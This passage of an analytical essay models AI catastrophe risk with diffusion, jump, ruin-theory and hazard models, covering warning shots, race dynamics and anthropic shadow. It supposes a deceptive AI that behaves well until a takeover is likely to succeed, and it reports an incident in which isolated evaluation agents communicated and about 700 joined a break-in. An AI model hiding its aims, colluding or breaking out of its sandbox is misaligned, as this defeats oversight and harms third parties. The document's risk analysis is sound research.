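Reducing volatility may make people less likely to improve the drift. Many people expect a *warning shot*, a serious but survivable AI accident that persuades governments and companies to take safety more seriously, and lower volatility would make such accidents rarer. Suppose that the drift is −0.05 and that people react only if the margin falls by at least 0.5 within a year. At a volatility of 0.25, the chance of at least one such fall in a decade is 31 percent. Cutting volatility by 10 percent reduces that chance to 21 percent. If nothing else would make people reverse the drift, the lower chance of a warning shot could outweigh the benefits of greater stability.

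This objection applies to societies that respond to sudden events but ignore slow decline. In a boundary model, people who measured the margin directly would see it shrink whether volatility was high or low. Better measurement could therefore replace some of the warning that accidents provide, but only if governments were willing to act on a gradual trend.

Warning shots may also be less useful than people hope. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π, the system is safe and the first to deploy gains its value V. Otherwise, both rivals suffer the same loss D. If the winner takes everything, deploying first has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I, and letting the rival deploy has an expected payoff of −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe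 cancels, so deploying first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

With I = 10 and π = 0.8, a rival deploys once the system's value V reaches 12.5. If D is 100, deployment has a positive expected value for that rival only when V is above 37.5. If D is 1,000, V has to be above 262.5, but the rival still deploys at 12.5. A warning shot that made everyone fear catastrophe more would therefore not slow the race. It could speed the race up if each side believed that its own system was the safer one. Tan expects warning shots to help only if they lead to changes in incentives, such as making a company forfeit a large deposit if it deploys an uncertified system, or guaranteeing the loser a share of the winnings.

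The cancellation assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system. If waiting instead meant that nobody deployed for another year, safety research would continue, π would rise and the size of D would matter again. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that pauses does reduce the danger it faces, so a high hazard can lead it to hold back.

In Tan's model, the value V follows geometric Brownian motion, but neither its drift nor its volatility appears in the threshold for deployment. As Tan acknowledges, the threshold comes from comparing payoffs at the moment of decision and would be the same if V moved in jumps or along some other random path. The model therefore provides no evidence that more or less volatile AI progress would make the rivals more cautious. Volatility could still affect how soon V first reaches the threshold, but Tan leaves the timing of deployment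 to future research.

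## Adding sudden catastrophes that no margin can absorb

A diffusion moves continuously, so the margin in the running example has to pass through 0.5 and then 0.1 before it reaches zero. This usually leaves some time to react. Of the histories that fall to 0.5 and later end in catastrophe, half take more than 4.6 years to get from 0.5 to zero.

Some AI catastrophes might skip these stages. A modeller can allow for them by adding a residual hazard k that does not depend on the margin, or by adding shocks of random size that a wide enough margin can absorb. The calculations below apply standard theorems to illustrative numbers and are not published findings about AI, except where a named paper deals with AI directly.

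### Catastrophes without a near miss

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts gradual accounts of AI catastrophe with conventional ones, in which AI systems seize control rapidly. A rapid takeover could happen even if capabilities grew smoothly. A system that could deceive its developers and judge its own chances would have a reason to behave well until an attempt was likely to succeed, so there might be no failed attempts to learn from. Shared technology could also cause a sudden catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same models.

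Suppose one alarm sounds when the margin first falls to 0.1, another at 0.01, and so on. If the margin reaches zero continuously, every alarm sounds before the catastrophe, and the alarm times converge on its date. If the margin jumps from 0.8 to below zero, no alarm sounds beforehand. *First Passage through a Continuous Barrier* (Guillaume, 2026) proves that the date of such a jump is "totally inaccessible", which means that no series of alarms has any chance of converging on it.

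The proof assumes that the jumps do not come at predictable times, which may not hold for AI. A company knows when it will switch on a powerful new model, so even if nobody foresaw that the launch would go wrong, people would know when to watch for trouble.

Jumps also change what a hazard rate means. The hazard rates calculated for the running example apply to a forecaster who knows only that the world has survived so far. For someone who could watch a diffusing margin, the hazard rate would be zero as long as the margin was above zero. If the margin can jump, the hazard rate is positive even for this observer.

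### A residual hazard

With a residual hazard, the world survives to time t only if it avoids both the boundary and the sudden catastrophes. If the two dangers are independent, their survival probabilities multiply:

chance of surviving to t = (1 − P(by t)) · e^(−kt),

where P(by t) is the chance that the diffusion has reached zero.

With k at 0.1 percent a year, the running example has a 72.5 percent chance of surviving a century (0.801 × e^(−0.1)) and a 29.4 percent chance of surviving a millennium (0.798 × e^(−1)).

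| Years | Survival with the boundary alone | Survival with the residual hazard alone | Survival with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.8% | 99.0% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 80.1% | 90.5% | 72.5% |
| 1,000 | 79.8% | 36.8% | 29.4% |
| 10,000 | 79.8% | 0.005% | 0.004% |

A residual hazard of this size hardly matters over a decade. But the hazard from the boundary falls below 0.1 percent a year around year 45, and after that k is the larger of the two. Any positive k makes catastrophe eventually certain, as in the constant-hazard model.

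The best policy target therefore depends on the time horizon. Removing the boundary danger would raise the chance of surviving a century from 72.5 to 90.5 percent, whereas halving k would raise it only to 76.2 percent. But halving k would lengthen the world's average lifespan from about 800 years to about 1,600, whereas removing the boundary danger would lengthen it only to about 1,000.

A danger belongs in k only if the measures that widen the margin do not also reduce that danger. The state hazard in Gan's model does not belong there, because safety research both widens the margin and lowers the hazard. The value of k can also change over time, and permanent survival would be possible again if prevention made k fall fast enough.

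### How small a natural background rate can be

Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions could both contribute to k. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates how high the total extinction rate from natural causes could be, including unidentified ones, given that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a constant extinction rate k, the chance of lasting that long is e^(−200,000k). That chance is 10 percent if k is 1 in 87,000 a year, and one in a million if k is 1 in 14,000 a year.

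They conclude that the natural rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the probable limit to 1 in 870,000. At that rate, the natural risk over the next thousand years would be about 0.1 percent. The k of 0.1 percent a year used above is 14 times the loosest of these limits.

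Humanity's record of survival might be misleading, because nobody could have studied it if humanity had died out early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If that ability arises by a single chance step, a species with a high extinction rate either acquires it early or dies out first. A long record is therefore still evidence against a high rate, and correcting for the bias loosens the limits on that rate by less than a factor of two.

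The record would be uninformative if the ability always took close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some groups in Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

None of these limits applies to AI, because they cover only dangers that have stayed constant or declined over human history. The method bounds the average rate over the whole record, and a new danger barely changes that average. If AI had carried a hazard of 10 percent a year for the past five years, the average over 200,000 years would have risen by 1 in 400,000 a year. The limits also cover only extinction, so they exclude a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

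Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, though they admit the evidence is thin. Their example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their highest upper bound on the annual risk from natural causes. They include artificial general intelligence among the technologies that could bring further risks.

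### Shocks that a wide margin survives

A wide enough margin would absorb many sudden setbacks. The standard insurance model for this, the *Cramér–Lundberg model*, grew out of work by the actuary Filip Lundberg in 1903. Premiums raise an insurer's reserve u at a steady rate c, and claims of average size m arrive at random at a rate λ. If the reserve represents a safety margin, c is the yearly improvement in safeguards and each claim is a sudden loss of safety. Koucha and Egidio dos Reis (2021) explain in *Approximations to ultimate ruin probabilities with a Wiener process perturbation* that ruin is certain unless c exceeds λm, the average loss per year.

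If the losses follow an exponential distribution, large losses are much rarer than small ones, and the model has an exact solution:

lifetime risk = (λm/c) · exp(−(1/m − λ/c)u).

*Singular Problems for Integro-Differential Equations in Dynamic Insurance Models* (2015) gives the same exponent. Even at u = 0, the risk is only λm/c, because the margin grows before the first shock.

Suppose that a shock comes once every 32 years on average and has an average size of 1, and that safeguards otherwise improve by 0.08125 a year. The margin then has the same average growth (0.05 a year) and variance (0.0625 a year) as in the running example. Starting from a margin of 1, the lifetime risk is 0.385 × e^(−0.615), or 20.8 percent, close to the diffusion's 20.2 percent. At wider margins, the two risks are no longer similar. The table also includes a version with smaller, more frequent shocks and the same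 average growth and variance.

| Starting margin | Diffusion | Shocks of average size 0.25, every 2 years | Shocks of average size 1, every 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2% | 22.8% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4.1% | 7.3% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.24% | 1.8% |

At a margin of 5, the lifetime risk with rare, large shocks is more than 50 times that of the diffusion. The drift-to-variance ratio μ/σ² is therefore no longer enough to determine lifetime risk. Carpenter and colleagues, whose model of AI losses includes both a diffusion and jumps, cite a similar result for life insurers. Ruin was more likely in a model with jumps than under geometric Brownian motion, even though the jump sizes followed a normal distribution, which has thin tails.

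### Why fat tails weaken a wide margin

With exponentially distributed losses, each extra unit of margin still divides the risk by a constant factor. This is no longer true if losses have fat tails, meaning that the chance of a loss above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential. *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2026) explains that the classical theory doesn't apply to such losses, because it relies on an average that is infinite for them.

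A wide margin usually fails in a different way when tails are fat. Exhausting it with thin-tailed losses takes an improbable run of shocks, but with fat-tailed losses one enormous shock is the likeliest cause. After t years the margin has grown to about u + (c − λm)t. Adding up, over all future dates, the rate at which single losses larger than this arrive gives

lifetime risk ≈ λ/(c − λm) · ∫ F(y) dy, integrated from u to infinity,

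where F(y) is the chance that a loss is larger than y. *Ruin probabilities in the Cramér-Lundberg model with temporarily negative capital* (2019) gives this approximation for wide margins alongside the exponential one for thin tails.

Suppose F(y) falls as 1/y³, so that losses twice as large are an eighth as common. The integral then falls as 1/u², and doubling a wide margin reduces the lifetime risk only to about a quarter. In the example with exponential losses of average size 1, doubling the margin from 5 to 10 divides the risk by 22, and doubling it again divides the risk by 470. If F(y) falls only as 1/y^1.5, the margin must be four times as wide to halve the risk.

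Uncertainty about how often shocks arrive increases the risk further. *Modified ruin probability for a Cramér-Lundberg model* (2026) shows that for wide margins, the risk is proportional to the average of λm/(c − λm) over the possible arrival rates. If c is 0.1 and the average loss is known to be 0.05 a year, this factor is 1. If the average loss is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.09, the factor is 4.6, because the margin barely grows when the average loss is 0.09.

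Some evidence suggests that losses from AI are moving towards fat tails. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents seem to be getting rarer relative to use while the largest losses per incident are growing. It warns that losses could become heavy-tailed if companies do little to control extreme risks. People proposing an insurance market have an interest in stressing large losses, and lawsuits over chatbots and agents are a weak guide to civilisation-scale losses. Even so, a modeller needs a reason to assume thin tails.

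### What intervention can reach

Nagaraj and Lee, both Federal Reserve staff, distinguish the gradual erosion of a financial AI agent's safety margin from a sudden, irreversible step, such as sending a payment that cannot be recalled. Their central result is that intervening while the agent is running can reduce the danger from gradual erosion but not from an irreversible step, which only prevention beforehand can reduce.

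Responding faster to other problems does not change the jump's hazard rate, so this rate behaves like the residual hazard k. Removing an agent's ability to take the irreversible step can lower it. Nagaraj and Lee also recommend reducing how many institutions depend on the same underlying model, so that one fault cannot affect them all.

The result follows almost directly from the assumptions that the jump is instantaneous and that nothing done during operation changes its rate. These are reasonable for a payment that takes a fraction of a second, but less convincing for a takeover that needs months of preparation, or if people could switch off a suspicious system before it acted. Nagaraj and Lee describe their parameters as illustrative and regard estimating real ones as the main open problem.

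Prevention can also limit the size of a jump. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, if no single loss can exceed some maximum, the risk again falls exponentially as the margin widens, although slowly if the maximum is high. Keeping some essential services independent of AI might limit losses in this way.

### A test for the modeller

Sudden shocks leave some risk that reducing ordinary volatility cannot remove. Suppose the running example also faced shocks that arrive once a century on average, with exponentially distributed sizes averaging 1. Its lifetime risk would rise from 20.2 to 33.6 percent. Halving the ordinary volatility would cut the risk to 0.2 percent without the shocks, but only to 12.0 percent with them. Even with no ordinary volatility, the shocks would keep the risk at 9.0 percent.

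*Risk theory for the compound Poisson process that is perturbed by diffusion* (1991) separates ruin by ordinary fluctuation, which takes the margin to zero, from ruin by a sudden loss. In this example, halving the volatility reduces the chance of ruin by fluctuation from 24.3 to 1.9 percent. The chance of ruin by a sudden loss rises slightly, from 9.3 to 10.1 percent, because some of the worlds that avoid ruin by fluctuation are later ruined by a sudden loss.

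Before recommending a policy that makes AI progress steadier, a modeller should therefore ask whether lower day-to-day volatility would change the size or frequency of the worst jumps for each type of catastrophe. It might if the worst shocks are larger versions of ordinary ones, such as software failures that spread further than usual. Releasing AI systems in smaller steps could then shrink both. But if the catastrophe comes from a deceptive system waiting for its opportunity, calmer years beforehand might change nothing. The modeller should then give it a separate jump term that the policy leaves unchanged.

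## Estimating drift and volatility from a short record of survival

The running example uses illustrative values for drift and volatility. Estimating them would require a record of how the safety margin has moved, and for advanced AI that record could cover only a few years. The calculations below apply standard statistics to illustrative numbers and are not published findings about AI.

### Why drift is harder to measure than volatility

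The natural estimate of the drift is the margin's total change divided by the length of the record, so it depends only on the first and last readings. *Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (Hakoyama, 2025) gives the standard error of this estimate as σ/√T for a record of T years, however many readings it contains. Measuring the margin daily instead of yearly therefore doesn't make the estimated drift more accurate.

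In the running example, the standard error of the drift estimate is 0.08 after ten years, which is larger than the drift of 0.05. After a century it falls to 0.025, which puts the true drift two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Even then, the estimate falls short of the threshold about half the time. A drift of μ is two standard errors from zero after 4σ²/μ² years, which is about six years for a drift of 0.2 in either direction and 2,500 years for a drift of 0.01.

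Volatility is much easier to measure than drift because every reading adds information about the size of the fluctuations. With n independent changes, the standard error is roughly 1/√(2n) of the volatility. Ten years of accurate monthly readings would give the running example's volatility to within about 6.5 percent. An error of that size in either direction would put the estimated lifetime risk between 16 and 24 percent, while an error of one standard error in the drift would put it between 1.6 and 100 percent.

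The problem is worst when the true drift is close to zero. Bouthelier-Madre and Escudero call firms in this position the "most undecidable", because a small calibration error can reverse the forecast of whether they will eventually default.

Ten parallel records with independent shocks, each ten years long, would give as accurate an estimate of a shared drift as one 100-year record. But AI companies use similar methods and face the same economy, so their shocks are probably correlated. If the correlation were 0.5, using ten records instead of one would reduce the standard error only from 0.079 to 0.059.

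Measurement error also makes the volatility look too high. If each reading of the margin has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, a true volatility of 0.25 would look like 0.38 with yearly readings. It would look like 1.0 with monthly readings, because the errors are large compared with a month's real movement. COSEWIC, the committee that assesses endangered wildlife in Canada, notes in its guidance that one common method attributes all year-to-year variation to the environment, while others allow for counting errors.

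A reading that is too high makes the next change look too low, so such errors largely cancel over longer periods. Hakoyama uses this cancellation to estimate volatility from long-run variation. In the example, changes over ten years would give an apparent volatility of 0.27, close to the true value, but a short record contains few ten-year changes.

### What conservation biologists learned

Biologists, who model the logarithm of population size with the same diffusion, have debated this problem for decades. Dennis, Munholland and Scott (1991) warned in *Estimation of growth and extinction parameters for endangered species* that a species with a negative average growth rate may prosper for a while, and one with a positive rate may become endangered. For example, with a drift of −0.05 and the running example's volatility, a margin that starts at 1 has a 26 percent chance of being above 1 after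 ten years.

According to Hakoyama, Donald Ludwig argued in 1999 that short records leave wide confidence intervals for extinction risk, and that ignoring them could lead to over-optimism. A year later, John Fieberg and Stephen Ellner concluded that forecasts are reliable only over a period 10 to 20 percent as long as the record. By that rule, a forecast for the next century would need 500 to 1,000 years of data, and ten years of data on AI would support a forecast for the next one or two years.

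In the running example, suppose a ten-year record ends with the margin at 1 and an estimated drift of 0.05. Even if the modeller knows the volatility exactly, the 95 percent confidence interval for the drift runs from about −0.105 to 0.205. Drifts in that interval imply a risk below 0.1 percent over the next year, but between 0.1 and 66 percent over the next ten.

In a more encouraging test on 21 well-monitored populations, published in 2000, Barry Brook and colleagues found that forecasts from earlier data closely matched what happened later. Ellner and colleagues replied that the forecasts were right on average but too uncertain for individual species. This matters for AI because there is only one world, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out across many cases.

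Elizabeth Holmes and colleagues then found fairly narrow intervals for many vertebrates with only 20 years of data. Ellner and Holmes resolved the disagreement together. Ellner and Holmes (2008), in *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)*, give a formula for the narrowest interval a record can support. If the estimated risk is P̂, the forecast covers T years and the record contains n yearly changes, the 95 percent interval runs between

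Φ(Φ⁻¹(P̂) − 1.96√(T/n)) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(P̂) + 1.96√(T/n)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. The formula assumes that the volatility is known and that σ√T is small compared with the distance to the boundary.

If the record is as long as the forecast and the estimated risk is 50 percent, the interval runs from 2.5 to 97.5 percent. If the record is five times as long as the forecast, the interval still runs from 19 to 81 percent. But if the estimated risk is 0.1 percent, a record as long as the forecast gives an upper limit of only 13 percent.

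Low volatility therefore helps mainly by pushing the risk towards 0 or 100 percent, where estimates are more precise. The median volatility in the vertebrate data was 0.08, while studies that found extremely wide intervals typically used volatilities of 0.3 to 0.7. Ellner and Holmes examined a species declining by about 10 percent a year with a volatility of 0.25, the same as in the running example. They concluded that reducing the uncertainty would take much more than 25 years of data.

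Hakoyama comes to a similar conclusion with a method that also allows for uncertainty in the volatility. In Hakoyama's simulations, 95 percent intervals calculated as if the volatility were known missed the true risk 27 percent of the time on average, instead of 5 percent. The new method's intervals missed it 5.3 percent of the time.

Hakoyama's method, applied to two 64-year harvest records for the Japanese eel, gives extinction risks far below the thresholds for a threatened species, with narrow intervals. The eel's official status is Endangered because its numbers have fallen steeply, but a steep decline does not necessarily make extinction likely soon if the population is very large.

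For AI, a short record could likewise show that the near-term risk is low if the margin is wide enough. If the ten-year record above had ended with a margin of 5 instead of 1, the risk over the next ten years would be below one in a million across the whole confidence interval for the drift. This estimate would cover only dangers that reduce the margin gradually. Ellner and Holmes warn that extreme catastrophes are hard to estimate because they are rare, and that unexpected changes in conditions can invalidate a forecast based on past fluctuations.

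### How survival distorts the record

Only people in surviving worlds can study their own past. On average, their records show more upward drift than the underlying process has, because a margin that happened to rise was less likely to hit zero.

To see how large this effect is, let S(x) be the chance of survival from a margin of x. Over a short period, upward and downward shocks are equally likely, but upward shocks leave a higher chance of survival and are therefore more common among survivors. In surviving worlds, the drift at margin x appears to be

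μ + σ² · S′(x)/S(x),

where S′(x) is the increase in the chance of survival per unit of extra margin. In the running example, S(1) is 0.798 and S′(1) is 0.323. Among worlds that survive for ever, the drift at a margin of 1 therefore looks like 0.075 instead of 0.05.

The distortion is greater if the true drift is adverse. No world then survives forever, but some last a very long time. Historians in such a world, looking back at a period when the margin x was 1, would find that it was rising by an average of σ²/x, or 0.06 a year. This apparent drift is the same whether the true drift is −0.05 or −0.5, although such worlds are rarer when the drift is more adverse.

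The table compares this long-run effect with what a ten-year record would show, starting from a margin of 1.

| True drift | Average yearly change over ten years, among worlds that survive them | Apparent drift at a margin of 1, given very long survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.075 |
| 0 | 0.026 | 0.063 |
| −0.05 | −0.002 | 0.063 |

With a drift of −0.05, the average surviving world ends the decade with a margin of 0.98. Its inhabitants would see almost no change in the margin, even though about 41 percent of worlds like theirs had ended in catastrophe.

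### The anthropic shadow and its critics

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that survivors should correct for this effect by assuming that the past was more dangerous than it looks. Their argument is mainly about natural catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. They use the term *anthropic shadow* for the possible histories that would have left nobody to observe them.

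Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a supervolcanic eruption has an even chance of happening in each million-year period, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. The chance that a period contains an eruption that humanity survives is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the total chance that humanity survives the period is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. If humanity survived a period, the chance that it contained an eruption is therefore 0.05 / 0.55, or 1 in 11, instead of 1 in 2. They conclude that the historical record understates the probability of an eruption by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as survival becomes less likely, so they say people should take no confidence from the record about events that would certainly kill everyone.

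Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation leaves out the evidence from survival. If eruptions were common and usually fatal, humanity probably would not have lasted this long. Thomas argues that this evidence for a low rate exactly cancels the correction for hidden disasters, so the observed frequency remains a good guide if the record is long enough.

Suppose humanity has survived 11 periods, one of which contained an eruption, and that the eruption rate is either one in two or one in 11 per period. Among worlds that survive, exactly one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate, the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, the survival and the single eruption favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as if eruptions could not kill anyone.

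Thomas compares the problem to tossing a coin in front of a dog that sometimes barks at heads. The dog's silence is evidence that there were few heads. But once the owner has counted the heads, the silence is no further evidence of whether the coin is biased. Similarly, once people know how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal is no further evidence of how often eruptions occur.

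Picking cases because they had survived would still be misleading. In Thomas's example, a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is weak evidence about the diet, because the researcher could have found such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead chosen ten people at random when they were young and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet.

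Thomas applies the same criticism to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limits on natural extinction risk. Their correction for selection assumes that humans would eventually become able to study their past. Humans had to survive long enough to develop that ability, so its existence is evidence of a low extinction rate. If the calculation includes this evidence, the correction disappears, even if the ability always takes 200,000 years to develop.

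The argument relies on Thomas's still controversial assumption that people should match their confidence to known chances even when an outcome affects how many people will ever exist. Someone who started out not knowing which person they were could not always do this both before and after finding out. Thomas considers ordinary reasoning about chances more reliable than intuitions about that strange situation, and this seems reasonable.

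The same cancellation occurs in the boundary model. Suppose a forecaster thinks drifts of 0.05 and −0.05 are equally likely, and sees the margin rise from 1 to 1.5 over ten years. The odds are then 2.2 to 1 that the drift is positive. If the forecaster considered only how common such a rise is among surviving worlds, the odds would be 1.4 to 1. But a world with positive drift is about 1.55 times as likely to survive the decade, and counting survival as evidence too brings the odds back to 2.2 to 1.

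The forecaster should therefore use the record without correcting for survival. This is consistent with the table. If the true drift is −0.05, surviving observers overestimate it on average, but an observer who does not know the true drift cannot use that fact to correct the estimate.

Survival over a short period is weak evidence of a low hazard. Ten years without a sudden catastrophe rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, only a constant hazard above about 30 percent a year. To rule out smaller hazards, forecasters need other evidence.

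### What a near miss can reveal

Near misses show how low the margin has fallen. In the running example, the margin has a 28 percent chance of ever falling from 1 to 0.2. Of the worlds where this happens, 73 percent later suffer a catastrophe, so a world whose margin has fallen that far and recovered has been lucky.

People who can measure the margin accurately learn little about the drift from a near miss. The theorem in Huang's lecture notes implies that once they know where a diffusion started and ended, its lowest point gives no further information about its drift. The lowest point does help them estimate the volatility. Suppose the margin is 1 at the start and end of a decade and never hits zero. The chance that it fell below 0.2 during the decade is about 9 percent at a volatility of 0.25, but only 0.03 percent at half that volatility.

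In practice nobody can measure the margin this way, so a modeller has to infer it from incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and that about 700 had joined the attack. The incident was not an irreversible catastrophe, and several models could explain it.

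In a boundary model, the break-in could mean that safeguards were temporarily weak, which narrowed the margin and raised the danger until people repaired them. It could also mean that the margin had long been narrow without anyone knowing, in which case the incident should change the forecast even though the danger had not just risen. In a model with jumps, the break-in could be a sudden loss that the margin was wide enough to absorb. In a constant-hazard model, it could be one of many similar incidents, a small fraction of which would be catastrophic.

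One incident is not enough to choose between these explanations. Suppose one model predicts such an incident every three years on average and another every ten. The probability of exactly one incident in three years is 37 percent under the first model and 22 percent under the second, so observing one favours the first by only 1.7 to 1.

It is also unclear how often such an incident would be fatal. If incidents happen every three years and one in ten is fatal, the hazard is 3.3 percent a year. If one in 10,000 is fatal, it is 0.003 percent. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, criticises an extrapolation from smaller events to extinction for this reason. The extrapolation extended a trend that held over three orders of magnitude by another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the resulting probability would be at least 1,000 times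 lower.

More detailed evidence about incidents could help, such as which safeguards failed, how many others would have had to fail before the damage became irreversible, and whether the same weakness had contributed to earlier incidents. The developers' response also matters, since an incident that leads to lasting improvements in safeguards could raise the drift.

### Fitting a model to forecasts

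Without a usable record, a modeller could choose the drift and volatility to match expert forecasts, but a forecast for one date is not enough to determine both. For instance, the running example and the driftless boundary model have the same ten-year risk, but their risks over a century are 20 and 58 percent, respectively.

Setting the starting margin to 1 only fixes the unit, and leaves two parameters, drift and volatility. Forecasts for two dates can determine them, and a third can test whether the model fits. As a quick check, the modeller can also convert each probability into a cumulative hazard. The cumulative hazard after a century is only 2.6 times as large as after a decade in the running example, whereas it would be ten times as large if the hazard were constant.

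The dates need to be far enough apart. After 20 years, the risk is 13.8 percent in the running example and 15.7 percent with a constant hazard that matches its ten-year risk. Forecasters who round to the nearest 5 percent would answer 15 percent in both cases.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts of the probability of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100 to estimate how much the annual risk of death rises once a dangerous period, the "time of perils", begins. The forecasts have to be consistent with one another. If forecasters gave a 5 percent chance of a major pandemic by 2100 and a 5 percent chance of extinction from one by then, they would imply that every such pandemic kills everyone.

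The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, produced a large set of long-range forecasts. According to a forum post by Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) and 89 experts took part. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, so its forecasts are a poor guide to what people think about AI risk now.

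Even current forecasts would measure only what people believe. A forecaster who is unsure of the drift gives probabilities averaged over many possible drifts, and there may be no single drift that reproduces them at every date. A good fit would show that the forecasts are consistent with a boundary model, but not that the world follows one.

### When boundary and hazard models look the same

Someone who could watch a diffusing margin would see catastrophe approach. Most people have to judge the margin from incomplete evidence, and for them catastrophe can arrive without warning, as if at a hazard rate. Darrell Duffie and David Lando proved this in 2001 for firms whose investors see only imperfect accounts. Applied to a safety margin, their result is

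hazard rate = σ²/2 × the slope at zero of the observer's probability density for the margin.

Aalen and Gjessing's formula for surviving paths has the same form, but here the density describes what one observer believes about one world. Suppose an observer thinks the margin is probably around 1 but might be close to zero, and expresses this belief as the density 4x·exp(−2x), which has a mean of 1. Its slope at zero is 4, so with a volatility of 0.25 the hazard rate is 12.5 percent a year. If an inspection then showed that the margin was exactly 1, the hazard rate at that moment would be zero. The inspection would show that there was still time to act, but it would not widen the margin.

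A boundary model can reproduce a constant hazard exactly. Suppose the drift is −0.05, the volatility is 0.25 and the unknown starting margin is drawn from the quasistationary distribution for this drift. The hazard is then 2 percent a year at every date. No record of the dates of catastrophes could distinguish this model from a constant-hazard model with the same rate, but widening the margin would delay catastrophe only in the boundary model.

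Hazard models can also approximate a boundary model whose risk falls over time. Suppose there is a 79.8 percent chance that the world faces no risk and a 20.2 percent chance that it faces a constant hazard of 5.2 percent a year. The average hazard then declines over time, as it does whenever a constant hazard is uncertain.

| Risk of catastrophe within | Running example | Mixture of two constant hazards |
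|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.003% | 1.0% |
| 5 years | 3.1% | 4.6% |
| 10 years | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 20 years | 13.8% | 13.1% |
| 100 years | 19.9% | 20.1% |
| Unlimited time | 20.2% | 20.2% |

After the first few years the two columns are almost identical, but for different reasons. In the running example, every world starts in danger and most become safer as their margins grow. In the mixture, no world becomes safer, and people only learn which kind of world they live in. Faster growth of the margin would lower the risk in the first case but have no effect in the second. To distinguish the two, a modeller would need evidence about the margin itself, such as repeated tests of whether safeguards were keeping up with AI capabilities.

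A 2026 comparison by Sepulveda-Jimenez shows how much the choice of model can matter even when the models use the same forecasts. It estimates the probability of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation within 1,000 years using three hazard models: one with a time of perils, a Markov chain in which several risks compete, and one in which the hazard depends on how technological capabilities and governance develop.

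Sepulveda-Jimenez fits the models to the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100 and uses humanity's long survival to constrain the estimate of natural background risk. The median probability of collapse still ranges from about 1 percent to about 49 percent, depending on the model and its assumptions. This range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model. The forecasters also estimated the probability of "extinction", while the models predict "unrecoverable collapse", and the forecasts provide almost no evidence of how closely the two correspond.

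Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that any single figure for long-term existential risk depends mainly on the model structure the modeller chooses. The exact range depends on which three structures are compared, but structure will always matter to some extent because the forecasts stop at 2100, and the risk for more than nine of the ten centuries has to come from the models.
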